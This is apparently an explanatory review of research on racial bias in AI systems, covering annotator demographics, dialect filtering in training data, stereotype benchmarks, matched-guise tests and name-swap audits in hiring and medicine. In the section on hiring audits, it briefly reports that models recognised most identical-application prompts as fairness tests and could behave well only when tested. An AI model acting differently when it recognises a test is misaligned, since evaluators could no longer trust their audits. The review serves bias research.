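The reason is statistical. Suppose two programs are equally accurate and their errors each have a variance (a measure of scatter) of *v*. If the correlation between their errors is *r*, then:

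- variance of the averaged prediction's error = *v* × (1 + *r*) ÷ 2

With a correlation of 0.8, averaging removes only 10% of the variance. With a correlation of 0.4, it removes 30%. (These correlations are invented for illustration.)

But averaging doesn't remove an error that all the programs share. If every program underestimates women's scores by five points, so does the average of any two. A mixed team could therefore be more accurate overall but just as biased against women. Averaging would reduce the bias only if the programs erred in opposite directions, for example if one underestimated women's scores and another overestimated them. Real teams also usually argue and settle on one design rather than average separate programs, and the experiment did not test whether that process keeps the benefit.

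### Who labels the data

Identity could matter more when developers ask people for opinions. To build a filter for toxic language, a developer pays annotators to rate posts and trains the filter to imitate their ratings. If the annotators misread African American English (AAE), the filter may learn the same mistake.

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and measured their beliefs. Ratings of anti-Black posts varied far more with annotators' beliefs than with their race. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were much less likely to rate the posts as racist (a correlation of −0.57, or about a third of the variation in ratings). Black annotators found the same posts only slightly more offensive than white annotators did, at 3.85 against 3.59 out of 5.

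The researchers expected white annotators to rate posts in AAE as more offensive than Black annotators would, but found no significant difference. This is weak evidence that no difference exists, because the study had only five AAE posts and about 83 Black annotators. The true gap could be as large as the one for anti-Black posts. In a second study, with 173 annotators and 571 posts, conservatives rated AAE posts as more offensive and more racist than liberals did.

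In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) analysed four large collections of ratings of harmful language. In the three that recorded race or ethnicity, neither consistently predicted the ratings on its own. The wording of the post, the annotator's attitudes, and combinations of the two mattered more. For example, women may rate slurs about prostitution as more toxic than men do, even if the sexes agree about most other posts.

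Some earlier studies may have found stronger effects of race because they treated every rating as independent. One of the collections has about 13,000 ratings from only 262 people, or about 50 each, so a few unusually strict annotators from one group can make the whole group look strict. When Maurer and colleagues accounted for differences between individuals, the demographic effects that an earlier study had found in that collection disappeared. But their method is deliberately cautious and may miss small effects.

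Annotators' race does seem to affect how they rate some material. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), non-Black annotators rated content aimed at Black people as more toxic than Black annotators did. Sap and colleagues found the reverse for anti-Black posts, so the direction probably depends on the posts. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports that annotators' race strongly affected ratings of politeness, while demographics in general had little effect on ratings of chatbot safety. Members of a group also disagree with each other, so one Black annotator can't speak for all Black people. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), for example, describes mixed attitudes within communities towards reclaimed slurs.

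Even when a group sees a post differently, a majority vote can leave its view out of the final label. Suppose 13% of annotators are Black, as in Sap and colleagues' larger study, and three random annotators label each post. About 66% of posts would have no Black annotator, and Black annotators would be the majority on fewer than 5%. Hiring a few more Black annotators would barely change the labels unless the developer also changed how it assigned posts or combined the ratings.

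### Why algorithms from Asia do not settle the matter

A Chinese algorithm may do well on East Asian faces because of its developers' ethnicity, but a company in China also has easier access to photographs of East Asian people, and customers who would complain if the software mistook them for one another. Because the team and the data changed together, we can't tell from the algorithm's performance alone whether the team's ethnicity made a difference.

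Data alone can produce a racial gap, but the team could still be an earlier cause, since its make-up may influence which data it collects. Comparing Chinese and American companies can't separate the team's effect from the data's. A more informative comparison would be between teams of different make-up in the same city, with access to the same photographs. Better still, a researcher could assign developers at random to mixed or uniform teams, let each team collect its own data and design its own tests, and measure the error rates. Nobody appears to have done this. *Seeking More Objective AI Algorithms* (Klein, 2020) quotes Cowgill complaining of a general "lack of empirical data about AI process and outcomes".

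### What a reviewer can ask for

A reviewer checking whether a team's make-up affected a product will learn more from the team's records than from a company-wide diversity report. The most useful record of testing is a dated list of the groups the team planned to test the product on, with the name of whoever chose them. If the team wrote the list after the results came in, it may have left out groups on which the product performed badly. The reviewer should also ask which groups the team considered and dropped, and whether anyone outside the team could add one.

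For labelled data, the reviewer needs to know how many annotators from each group rated each item, what instructions they had, and how the developer settled disagreements. Many developers of training data can't or won't provide this information. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, found that 78 of them, more than half, did not report who the annotators were. But *Beyond Consensus* (2026) lists several datasets that include each annotator's ratings, race, age and sex, so publishing these details is feasible. With this data, a reviewer can check whether Black annotators disagreed with the final label more often than others.

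It is harder to find out whether managers overruled people who objected. West and colleagues describe how Amazon tried to discredit research that found racial and gender bias in its face analysis software. Those critics were outsiders, though, and a company may attack an unwelcome finding whoever produced it. To learn what happened inside a company, a reviewer can ask who had the authority to stop the release, what error rate would have made them stop it, and whether they had ever stopped one before. The reviewer should also ask for any written objections and the replies to them. If a tester reported a racial gap and the product went on sale unchanged, a more diverse team would not have helped unless its members had more power.

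## Testing language models for racial stereotypes

A language model can pick up racial stereotypes from the people who rate text. It may also pick them up from the web pages it first learns to predict, or from the software that selects those pages and later grades its answers. Haq and Saldías take two figures about these routes from earlier papers, where both figures mean something slightly different.

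### Where the bias enters

*Data Caricatures* (2025), by Deas, Vente and colleagues, estimates that African American English (AAE) makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in each of 12 major open collections of training text. The estimates rely on a crude dialect classifier. When three native speakers checked texts it had flagged, they found recognisable AAE in fewer than half, and many of the others were lists of search terms or artists' names. The true shares could therefore be lower, although the classifier may also have missed some AAE.

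Haq and Saldías blame the scarcity on filters, programs that discard pages a developer considers toxic or low-quality. The original study partly supports them. Of 16 automated filters, 13 were more likely to discard AAE than the English associated with white Americans. One collection, C4, exists with and without its banned-word filter, and the study's counts imply that this filter removed about 37% of the documents flagged as AAE but only 8% of all documents. Even without this filter, AAE made up just 0.11% of C4, so the filter can't explain most of the scarcity. Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may matter more, because transcripts of everyday speech are rare online.

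Scarcity explains why a model might misinterpret AAE, but not why it would associate its speakers with negative traits. Those associations must come from the kinds of text in which the dialect appears. The native speakers judged that about half of the C4 texts with AAE features were probably not by a native speaker, and some came from companies imitating the dialect to sell things. They also judged that about a quarter of the flagged texts reinforced stereotypes, but they agreed on which ones no more often than chance. Hofmann and colleagues point to parodies of Black speech as another likely source. They also found that larger models were better at predicting AAE text but showed stronger covert stereotypes about its speakers.

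The second figure concerns reward models, which learn from human ratings which of two answers people prefer and then grade a language model's answers in post-training. *Rejected Dialects* (2025), by Mire, Aysola and colleagues, tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and used fixed rules to translate the prompts and answers into AAE. On average, the models picked the better answer 4 percentage points less often in AAE, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. Haq and Saldías cite this as a 4% loss of accuracy and as evidence that reward models dislike AAE, but the test measured how accurately the models chose between two answers that were both in AAE. When a user asked for their partner's iPhone PIN in standard English, one model scored the answer that refused higher. In AAE, it scored the answer that gave the PIN higher.

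Mire and colleagues tested separately whether reward models score text lower for being in AAE. All 17 models scored answers machine-translated into AAE lower than the originals. When people had written the AAE, nine models scored it higher than standard English, six scored it lower and two showed no clear difference. The translation rules may have produced clumsy text that deserved lower scores, but the human-written texts were mostly tweets with no question attached, unlike what reward models normally grade. The evidence that this stage of training penalises AAE is therefore suggestive at best.

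### Question sets

The oldest common tests ask a model to choose between a stereotype and an alternative. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2025) gives an example from one such test, StereoSet: "Girls tend to be more *soft/determined/fish* than boys". The first option is the stereotype, the second contradicts it, and the third is unrelated. Items about race use the same format. A model counts as biased if it consistently picks the stereotype.

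CrowS-Pairs contains 1,508 pairs of sentences covering nine kinds of bias, including race. One sentence in each pair expresses a stereotype and the other goes against it. *MASCRDM* (2026) describes how to score a model that predicts text from left to right:

1. For each sentence, add up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to each word (or part of a word), given the words before it.
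2. Count the pair as stereotypical if the stereotypical sentence has the higher total.
3. Calculate the score for the whole set:

- stereotype score = 100 × (stereotypical pairs ÷ all pairs)

A score of 50 means no overall preference, but a model that guesses at random would also score about 50. The count also doesn't measure the strength of each preference, so a sentence that is barely more probable counts as much as one that is a thousand times more probable. And because the total includes the word for the group, the model may prefer a sentence only because that word is more common.

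BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions, has a clearer standard because each question has a correct answer. In an invented example, a Black man and a white man leave a shop, and the question asks which of them stole something. The ambiguous version doesn't identify the thief, so the correct answer is "Unknown". The other version identifies him, which tests whether a stereotype can override the evidence. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025) notes that StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs have no such correct answer, only a label for which option is the stereotype.

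Critics say the sets are poor measures of stereotyping. *Detecting Linguistic Indicators for Stereotype Assessment with Large Language Models* (2025) says the contrasting sentences in CrowS-Pairs usually just negate or reverse a stereotype, in ways people don't naturally write. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) adds that some of them sound implausible. A model might assign a higher probability to the stereotypical sentence because the other one reads oddly, which would push its score above 50 even if it were unbiased. Some researchers now use a revised version of CrowS-Pairs, as *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) does.

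A newer test shows how hard these scores are to interpret even with natural text. Sun (2026), in *From Language to Country to Valence*, took Reddit posts containing stereotypes and asked six models ten times per post to choose between two versions, such as one about a Black person and one about a white person. If a model picks the stereotypical version *X* times out of ten, then:

- imbalance = 2 × |*X* − 5| ÷ 10

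A model scores 1 if all ten of its choices match the stereotype or if all ten go against it. Choosing by coin flip gives an average score of 0.246. On English posts about race, three open models scored between 0.28 and 0.34, while GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored between 0.17 and 0.19. Sun warns that a low score does not prove a model is fair. A model that always chose the first option would score zero if the tester swapped the order in exactly half the trials.

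Biased models can also pass these tests. Haq and Saldías describe a study by Bai and colleagues in which GPT-4 showed little or no bias on BBQ but significant bias on less direct tests, where race was the worst category. If newer models do better on BBQ, that would be only weak evidence that they are fair, because the questions have been public since 2022 and developers may have trained on them.

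### The matched-guise test

Sociolinguists have long studied prejudice by playing listeners recordings in two dialects and asking them to judge the speakers. Hofmann and colleagues adapted this matched-guise test for language models:

1. Take a text in AAE and another in standard American English.
2. Put each into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be".
3. Record the probability that the model gives to each adjective on a list, such as "lazy" or "intelligent", as the next word.
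4. Repeat this with many more texts and several wordings of the prompt.

For texts in matched pairs, the strength of the link between an adjective and AAE is:

- association = average of log( probability after the AAE text ÷ probability after the standard text )

A positive number means the model associates the adjective more with AAE than with standard English. If the model always gave "lazy" a probability of 0.2% after AAE and 0.1% after standard English, the association would be log 2, or about 0.69. The method can detect a preference even when the model is very unlikely to write "lazy".

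The adjectives came from a series of studies, starting in 1933, that asked Americans to describe ethnic groups. Of the five adjectives that the older models (GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5) linked most strongly to African American English, three were "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". All three were also among the five that Americans most often chose for African Americans in 1933. Across all the models, the associations agreed most with the opinions Americans gave in 1933, and their agreement with the 2012 opinions was almost as low as chance.

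Hofmann and colleagues conclude that the models' covert stereotypes are more negative than any human stereotypes about African Americans recorded in an experiment. The comparison is uneven because the human studies named the group, which may have made people more careful, while the models were given only text in a dialect. This leaves stronger evidence that the models have negative stereotypes than that those stereotypes are worse than people's.

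The stereotypes also affected decisions. When the researchers asked the models to match speakers to jobs, the jobs least strongly linked to African American English (AAE) included psychologist, professor and economist, while the most strongly linked included cook, soldier and guard. The strength of a job's link to AAE explained about 19% of the variation in job prestige. In the hypothetical trials, dialect affected both the verdict and the sentence. When the models were told that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose death over life in prison in 27.7% of cases if the defendant's text was in AAE and 22.8% if it was in standard English.

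Hofmann and colleagues tested the effect of feedback training by comparing GPT-3, which had none, with its successor, GPT-3.5. The table shows how favourable each model's top adjectives were, on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

| | Asked about African Americans | Asked about the writer of an AAE text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (no feedback training) | 0.22 | −1.15 |
| GPT-3.5 (feedback training) | 1.05 | −1.03 |

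Only the improvement in the first column is statistically significant. The gap between the model's overt statements about Black people and its judgments of their dialect grew from about 1.4 to 2.1 points, because only the statements clearly improved. This fits the theory that feedback training hides the prejudice without removing it, but this compares only two models, which may also differ in other ways.

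### Nineteen newer models

The largest recent test, Törnberg's *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), collected over 4 million judgements from 19 models. These included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are newer than the models Hofmann tested but already behind the current leaders.

The first experiment was a name-swap test with 40 names for each of five groups. Each text was a bland introduction, saying for example that the person enjoys quiet moments at home. The models answered yes or no to 39 questions, such as whether the person was intelligent, lazy or hireable. Törnberg compared each minority group's share of "yes" answers with that for white names. After correcting for the number of tests, 116 of the 2,964 comparisons (about 4%) were statistically significant.

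Most differences were small. Eighteen of the 19 models rated people with Black names as more aggressive, but the average gap was 1.2 percentage points and was significant for only one model. The largest gap against Black names was for self-discipline, at 6.0 points. Models tended to rate people with Asian names as more intelligent (by 4.3 points) but less confident (by 3.6), and people with Hispanic names as more likely to be poor (by 2.2).

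All 19 models judged the same names and texts, so a quirk in the list could have pushed them all in the same direction. That makes the agreement of 18 models weaker evidence than agreement among 18 of 19 independent judges, which would be very unlikely by chance. The Black women's names include Bessie, Hattie, Mable and Earnestine, which suggest an elderly person as much as a Black one. The Arab names include Arlene and Rajesh, which most readers would not take for Arab names.

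In the second experiment, Törnberg wrote 15 introductions and 20 angry or frustrated messages in both standard English and AAE, without naming either dialect. The gaps were far larger than in the first experiment. The table shows how much a Black name and AAE each changed the share of "yes" answers, averaged over the 19 models.

| Question | Black name instead of white name | AAE instead of standard English |
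|---|---|---|
| Is the tone professional? | −0.9 points | −77.4 points |
| Is the speaker educated? | −2.0 points | −68.8 points |
| Is the person hireable? | +3.1 points | −30.5 points |
| Is the person self-disciplined? | −6.0 points | −14.8 points |

All 19 models rated the messages in African American English (AAE) significantly lower for professional tone and education, and 14 rated them significantly lower for hireability. The models also labeled the AAE messages angry 15.3 points more often and toxic 9.1 points more often. In an extreme case, Llama 4 Maverick never rated the writer of a standard English introduction as likely to have been in prison, but did so 22% of the time when the same introduction was in AAE.

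The number of judgements makes the dialect result look more secure than it is. About 4 million came from the name experiment and only 144,402 from the dialect experiment, where most questions used the same 15 introductions. Asking 50 times about the same text helps to estimate more precisely how a model judges that text, but it doesn't show how the model would judge other writing.

The hireability result is the most surprising, because the models favoured people with Black names but penalised people who wrote in AAE. An audit that only swapped names could therefore conclude that a model was fair or even biased in favour of Black applicants. Törnberg suggests that developers have overcorrected for the best-known test of hiring discrimination, which compares names, but haven't addressed dialect. This explanation is plausible but untested, and it doesn't account for Hispanic names, which brought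 no advantage.

### Why name studies disagree

A smaller study suggests that names are a weak cue to race. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) asked five small models which of two names best filled the blank in a sentence, such as one about somebody who had just turned 45, and collected 300,000 answers.

The order of the names mattered most. Depending on the model, the odds of choosing the first name over the second ranged from about 2.5:1 to 22:1. Gender came next, then age and popularity, and race had the least effect. Moving a typically white name from first place to second multiplied the odds of the model choosing the second name by between 0.88 and 1.47. In Bhetwal and colleagues' own table, two of the five models have a factor below 1, which means they leaned away from white names. Yet the researchers write that all the models lean towards whiter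 names.

This doesn't show that race rarely matters, since the researchers chose the sentences to suggest age or gender. A sentence about starting high school contains little that would lead a model to choose a white name over a Black one. The study is more useful as a warning that a tester who always put the white name first could mistake a preference for the first option for racial bias, and so overestimate that bias many times over. The strong effect of age is also a reason to be cautious about Törnberg's list of names.

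### When naming the group makes things worse

In Hofmann's tests, naming African Americans made the models more favourable. Two later studies found that naming a dialect could have the opposite effect.

*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on seven dialects, including Bavarian. The researchers described two writers to the model, one who used standard German and one who used a dialect. They either showed a sample of each person's writing or stated which variety each person wrote in. The model then had to assign adjectives to the writers or make a decision about them, such as which should visit a stall hiring psychiatrists and which a stall hiring farmworkers.

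Scores ran from −1 (always against the stereotype) to 1 (always with it). Given writing samples, GPT-5 Mini scored 0.91 on decisions about education, which means it made the stereotypical choice about 95% of the time. Some comparisons found a significant difference between naming the dialect and showing writing samples in it. Among these, naming the dialect produced the stronger bias in 70% of comparisons for adjectives and 88% for decisions. In each model family, the larger version was usually more biased than the smaller one.

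Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, found something similar for AAE. They used the same pairs of tweets as Hofmann and colleagues, and asked three models to rate each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. To measure the gap, they calculated an effect size called Cohen's *d*:

- *d* = average difference between the two ratings of a pair ÷ standard deviation of those differences

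By convention, a gap of 0.2 is small and one of 0.8 is large. When the models were given one tweet at a time, the gap in how articulate they rated the writing was between 0.59 and 0.69, and most other gaps were smaller. When they were given both versions of a tweet together, the gaps generally grew, by an average of 52% for DeepSeek-V3. Naming the dialects widened the gaps further for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini. But when the tweets appeared separately, naming the dialect slightly reduced the bias of two of the three models.

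How the tests present texts to the model may therefore explain part of the disagreement. Bui and colleagues always presented writers in pairs and made the model tell them apart, so even a slight preference could produce a score near 1. Törnberg also mixed the two dialects in batches of ten, which may have enlarged the gaps. Testing on single texts suits a model that scores applications one at a time, but side-by-side testing is necessary for a model that ranks candidates.

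The label used in the test also matters. Hofmann and colleagues named a race, while the two later studies named a way of writing. Training against overt racism may not cover the names of dialects, such as Bavarian or AAE. In that case, naming the dialect would only make it clearer to the model which stereotype to apply. Overt bias would then depend on which word the tester uses, and a model that describes Black people favorably could still describe a dialect unfavorably when it is named.

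Haq and Saldías found that Gemma 3 avoided more tasks for a user who said he was Black, but this may not show that models react to words for race. A safety filter that reacts to the word "Black" would more naturally produce outright refusals, and 98% of the failures they counted were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt. Only 38 were outright refusals, and the user who said he was white received the most of any profile, at 15. Qwen 3, the other model they tested, refused nobody. The cause may instead be something else about how Gemma reads a prompt with a biography in it.

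### Is it race or informality?

A model that rates African American English (AAE) lower might be reacting to register, the level of formality of a text. One of Hofmann's examples contains "cus they be feelin too real", which becomes "because they feel too real" in the standard version. The translation removes "be", which marks a repeated event in AAE grammar, but also "cus" and "feelin", which people of any race might write in a casual message. If the model rates the standard version higher, either change could be the reason.

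A good test adds a third version that is equally casual but has no AAE grammar, such as "cus they feel too real". Then:

- effect of AAE beyond informality = result for the AAE text − result for the equally casual text

Suppose a model labels the tone professional in 90% of standard English texts, 40% of casual texts and 25% of texts in African American English (AAE). The gap between standard English and AAE is 65 points, but only 15 of those points are specific to AAE, because casual texts also score 50 points below standard ones.

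Existing studies partly answer the objection. Hofmann and colleagues tested eight features of AAE one at a time, including "be" for repeated events and "finna" (about to), and each one evoked the stereotypes. Some of the eight, such as "ain't" and dropping the *g* from "-ing", are common in casual English generally, so the features particular to AAE are better evidence. Their comparison with Appalachian English is also useful, because Appalachian English is another low-status dialect, but people mostly associate it with white speakers.

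Bui and colleagues used Wikipedia articles in dialect, whose content was not casual. They also compared the dialect with standard German in which they had randomly altered about half the words. Every model was more biased against the dialect than against the altered text, except on friendliness. The bias is therefore unlikely to come only from models treating dialect as misspelled German, though the altered text does not represent informal writing well.

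The objection applies more strongly to Törnberg's experiment, because it compares AAE only with standard English and several of its AAE features are also common in casual speech. The largest gap, for professional tone, is the weakest evidence of racial bias, because many people would call "ain't" unprofessional whoever wrote it. The judgements about prison and drug use are better evidence, since a casual tone doesn't suggest that someone has been in prison.

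The distinction also affects how developers should fix the problem. Kondapally and colleagues retrained a small Llama model to give each AAE tweet the score it had given the standard version. When tweets were shown separately, the retraining narrowed the gap on about half the traits and widened it on others, and the paper is inconsistent about whether the gap on intelligence narrowed. When tweets were shown side by side, four gaps narrowed and eight widened. Even if it had worked, this kind of training would have taught the model to ignore informality along with dialect. That would be a mistake in a writing assistant, which should be able to tell a user that a cover letter sounds too casual.

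## Testing language models in hiring, medicine and moderation

A model can do badly on a stereotype test and still treat job applicants equally, and the reverse can also happen. To learn how a model behaves in a particular task, testers have to give it that task, such as deciding whom to interview, and change only the cue to race. When the cue is a name, such tests on recent models mostly find small differences in treatment, many of which favour Black people.

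### How to run a name-swap test

Economists developed the name-swap test by sending employers invented applications that differed only in the applicant's name. In one US experiment with more than 83,000 applications, distinctively Black names lowered the rate at which employers made contact by 2.1 percentage points, according to Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*. With a language model in place of the employer, the steps are:

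1. Write cases that resemble the real task, and ask someone who does the job to check them.
2. Copy each case, changing only the name, and use several names for each group.
3. Give the model every copy, and repeat some copies unchanged to see how often its answer varies anyway.
4. Compare the two decisions within each pair of copies.
5. Correct for the number of comparisons, since some will look significant by chance.

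Unrealistic cases can spoil a test. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of AI agents in hiring, lending and emergency triage, included a yes-or-no decision on whether to escalate each patient. A clinician rejected three of the cases marked as a clear "no", because triage decides who gets treated first and turns nobody away. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) began with cases that included the patient's own pain rating. Two of the four models copied that number every time, so their answers could not show bias, and Young and Matthews removed the rating.

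A single name can also skew a test's results. In the same study, Google's Gemma 3 rated the pain of every other group slightly higher than that of white men. Nearly all the difference came from one of the two white male names. The other groups scored 0.133 points higher than Greg Baker but only 0.010 points higher than Todd Walsh.

A test for bias must use the same cases for every group, which is easy to get wrong. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, at first seemed to find that rewording the instructions shifted a model's ratings against Black applicants by 0.32 points. But the Black names in that run happened to be on weaker applications. When the researchers compared names on the same applications, the effect shrank to 0.01 points.

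A model can also give different answers to the same prompt. When Young and Matthews gave the model Ministral 3 an identical prompt twice, its decision on whether to recommend a strong opioid differed in 16% of pairs. When they changed only the patient's name between prompts, the decision differed in 19%. A tester who measured only the second figure might wrongly conclude that names alter about one decision in five.

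Making many comparisons can mislead in a similar way. Young and Matthews made 1,386 comparisons between groups in their main study. At the usual 5% cutoff, chance alone could produce about 69 "significant" results. They found 25, and none remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

### How many pairs a test needs

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 models whether to interview invented applicants for about 6,000 real US job openings. The applicants in each of the 24,024 pairs had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black name.

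The oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, gave both applicants the same answer in 94% of pairs, and those pairs reveal nothing about a racial gap. In the rest, which can be called split pairs, it approved only the white applicant 953 times and only the Black applicant 443 times:

- gap = (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

McNemar's test, the standard check for paired decisions, uses only the two split counts, *b* and *c*:

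- test statistic = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² ÷ (*b* + *c*)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, and here it is about 186.

A tester can work out the necessary number of pairs in advance. Young and Matthews calculate the smallest gap that a test has an 80% chance of detecting as 2.80 × *s* ÷ √*n*, where *n* is the number of pairs and *s* is the standard deviation of the differences within pairs. For yes-or-no decisions, *s*² equals the share of split pairs minus the square of the gap, so:

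- pairs needed = (2.80 ÷ gap)² × (share of split pairs − gap²)

For a two-point gap, (2.80 ÷ 0.02)² is 19,600. If 5.8% of pairs split, as with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the tester needs 19,600 × (0.058 − 0.0004), or about 1,130 pairs. The next table applies the formula to three models that Gao and colleagues tested.

| Model | Share of split pairs | Pairs needed for a two-point gap | Pairs needed for a one-point gap |
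|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 2.3% | 440 | 1,800 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.8% | 1,130 | 4,500 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.2% | 3,000 | 11,900 |

Halving the gap to be detected roughly quadruples the number of applicants needed. Testing each applicant under both a white name and a Black name needs far fewer applicants than using separate groups. If the tester gave white names to one set of applicants and Black names to a different set, and the model approved about half of each, detecting a two-percentage-point gap would take about 9,800 applicants per group.

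These numbers are minimums. A tester who corrects for testing 14 models needs about 80% more pairs. The formula also assumes that the pairs are independent, and repeating a case adds less information than writing a new one. Young and Matthews's first study had at least 30 pairs per group, but they all came from six cases, and the study could not rule out gaps of about 20 points in opioid prescribing.

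### From favouring white names to favouring Black ones

In 2024, Wilson and Caliskan tested three embedding models, which turn texts into numbers so that software can rank résumés by how closely they fit a job. The models mostly favoured white-associated names, and they favoured female-associated names in only 11.1% of cases, a figure that Keita and colleagues quote. In newer studies, models make a decision instead of only ranking résumés by similarity, and the results are very different. The table shows six of the 14 models that Gao and colleagues tested.

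| Model | Released | Applicants approved | White rate minus Black rate (points) | Only white applicant approved | Only Black applicant approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | 953 | 443 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | 381 | 527 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | 1,460 | 2,183 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 2025 | 13% | −0.16 | 1,382 | 1,421 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 2026 | 78% | −0.14 | 871 | 904 |
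| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | 511 | 895 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo approved nearly everyone, so its two-point gap in approval rates meant it rejected Black applicants about a quarter more often than white ones. Of the 13 later models, none significantly favoured white names and nine significantly favoured Black names, or seven after correcting for the number of models.

Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations and suggest that post-training caused it. The finding that the later models don't favour white names is well supported. The evidence for a reversal is weaker because it depends on a single model from 2023. The study also did not compare models before and after post-training.

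A gap near zero can also hide a lot of disagreement. GPT-oss-120b gave different answers to the two applicants in nearly 12% of pairs, but the differences almost cancelled out. Either the name changed many decisions, some in each direction, or the model answered inconsistently even when the prompt stayed the same. Gao and colleagues set the models to always choose the most likely answer and treated the results as fixed, but Vohra and Ravikiran point out that this setting does not guarantee identical answers. Repeating some prompts unchanged would have shown which explanation was right.

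In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found much larger gaps in the same direction. With a plain prompt and an instruction not to discriminate, the models they tested treated Black and white applicants almost equally. Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name and location, and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details from Meta, the interview rates of GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash were 6 to 9 points higher for Black applicants. For the open model Mistral Small, the gap grew from 2 points to 11. These figures are averages over four versions of the instruction. The largest average was 12 points, and the gaps always favoured Black and female candidates.

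The praise for diversity in Meta's description doesn't seem to explain the gap, which stayed about the same after the researchers deleted those phrases. The gap disappeared in the three commercial models when they had to explain their reasoning before answering, but it came back when the researchers also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

### Why hiring results disagree

A slight preference changes a yes-or-no decision only for borderline candidates. Adding company details to the prompt, or asking for only the top 10% of candidates, can move the cutoff and so change how many candidates are near it, much as changing the match threshold does in face recognition. This may explain why the size of the gap between groups depends on the prompt, but not why a model favors one group over another. That probably depends more on how each developer trained the model.

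The bias that tests find also depends on the task. Keita and colleagues gave five models 2,484 résumés, each in 12 versions covering two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups, and asked for a salary estimate, a list of suitable jobs and a short recommendation. All five models estimated higher salaries for men, by 1% to 2.8%, while differences by race were less consistent between models. They also cite one earlier study in which models preferred white to Hispanic applicants and another in which a GPT model scored women higher and Black men lower.

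The comparison group may differ from the one the tester intended. Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the applicant's group. The models were right at least 98.5% of the time for the Black, Asian, Arab and Hispanic versions but only 8% of the time for the white versions, mostly because they answered that they could not tell. So the study compares minority applicants with applicants of no obvious race. The versions also listed memberships and languages, which an employer might value regardless of race.

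Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the form of the question could explain the conflict. Lukk's study of charity applications had found that models favoured minority applicants when rating people one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking people side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same pattern in hiring, lending and triage, using five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction. In yes-or-no decisions, the gap between Black and white names was 0.2 points, and the margin of error ruled out a gap larger than about half a point.

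They also tested whether their method could detect a gap by building artificial disadvantages into the triage data. The method estimated a disadvantage of 0.50 ranking positions as 0.48, and one of 0.10 as 0.08, which it could not distinguish from zero. Their finding is good evidence against large gaps, but it covers only 12 basic profiles in each field, and the prompts were short and plain. Karvonen and Marks also found very little bias with plain prompts.

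Being first on the list was worth 0.11 ranking positions, which was about as large as any effect of race, or larger. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed the models identical applications under different names and asked what the request was for, 89% of the answers called it a test of fairness or bias. Only 2% did so for disguised tests, in which the quality of the applications varied. Disguised tests are more trustworthy because a model could in principle behave well only when it recognises a test.

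### Pain, triage and a discredited kidney formula

US doctors undertreat pain in Black patients compared with white ones, and a model that learned from medical writing might do the same. Young and Matthews tested 17 models for this bias in November 2026. Their main evidence comes from 50 cases written by a clinician, in which they either stated the patient's race or implied it with a name. No racial difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study. In those 50 cases, the largest difference in pain ratings was 0.17 points out of ten.

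Six differences were significant when the researchers corrected only within each model's results, and all six favoured Black patients. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with its reasoning mode on, offered opioids to Black men about 10 percentage points more often than to white men.

The opioid results are less certain than the pain ratings. Many of the models offered an opioid to at least 95% of white men, so the cases may have been too clear-cut to reveal bias. The choice of model made far more difference than the patient's race. For the same white male patients, one model chose the high dose in 6% of its answers and another in 93%.

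An earlier test, described in Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), found more bias. Mount Sinai researchers gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models more often sent patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment. This is better treatment only if the patient needs it. The most striking figure, a six- to sevenfold increase in mental health referrals, applied to LGBTQIA+ patients, not to Black patients in general.

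The two studies' results may differ because they tested different decisions. A model that rates pain equally across races could still recommend different procedures or psychiatric care. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) cites another study in which stated or implied race changed four models' treatment advice for psychiatric cases. Large studies can also detect differences too small to matter. In *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, an audit of 25,380 assessments of dental X-rays, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended more invasive treatment for Black patients than for white ones. The difference was statistically significant but only 0.016 on the scale used.

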